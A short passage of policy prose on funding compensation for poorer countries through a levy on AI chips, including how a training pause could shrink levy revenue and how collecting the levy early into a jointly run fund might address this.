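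A pause could also reduce the revenue from a chip levy just when compensation is due, since companies that cannot train larger models may buy fewer chips. To avoid this, governments could start collecting the levy several years before any pause and keep the money in a fund that poorer countries help to run. If the pause never came, companies would probably want their money back, but poorer countries could answer that they had been carrying the risk in the meantime.
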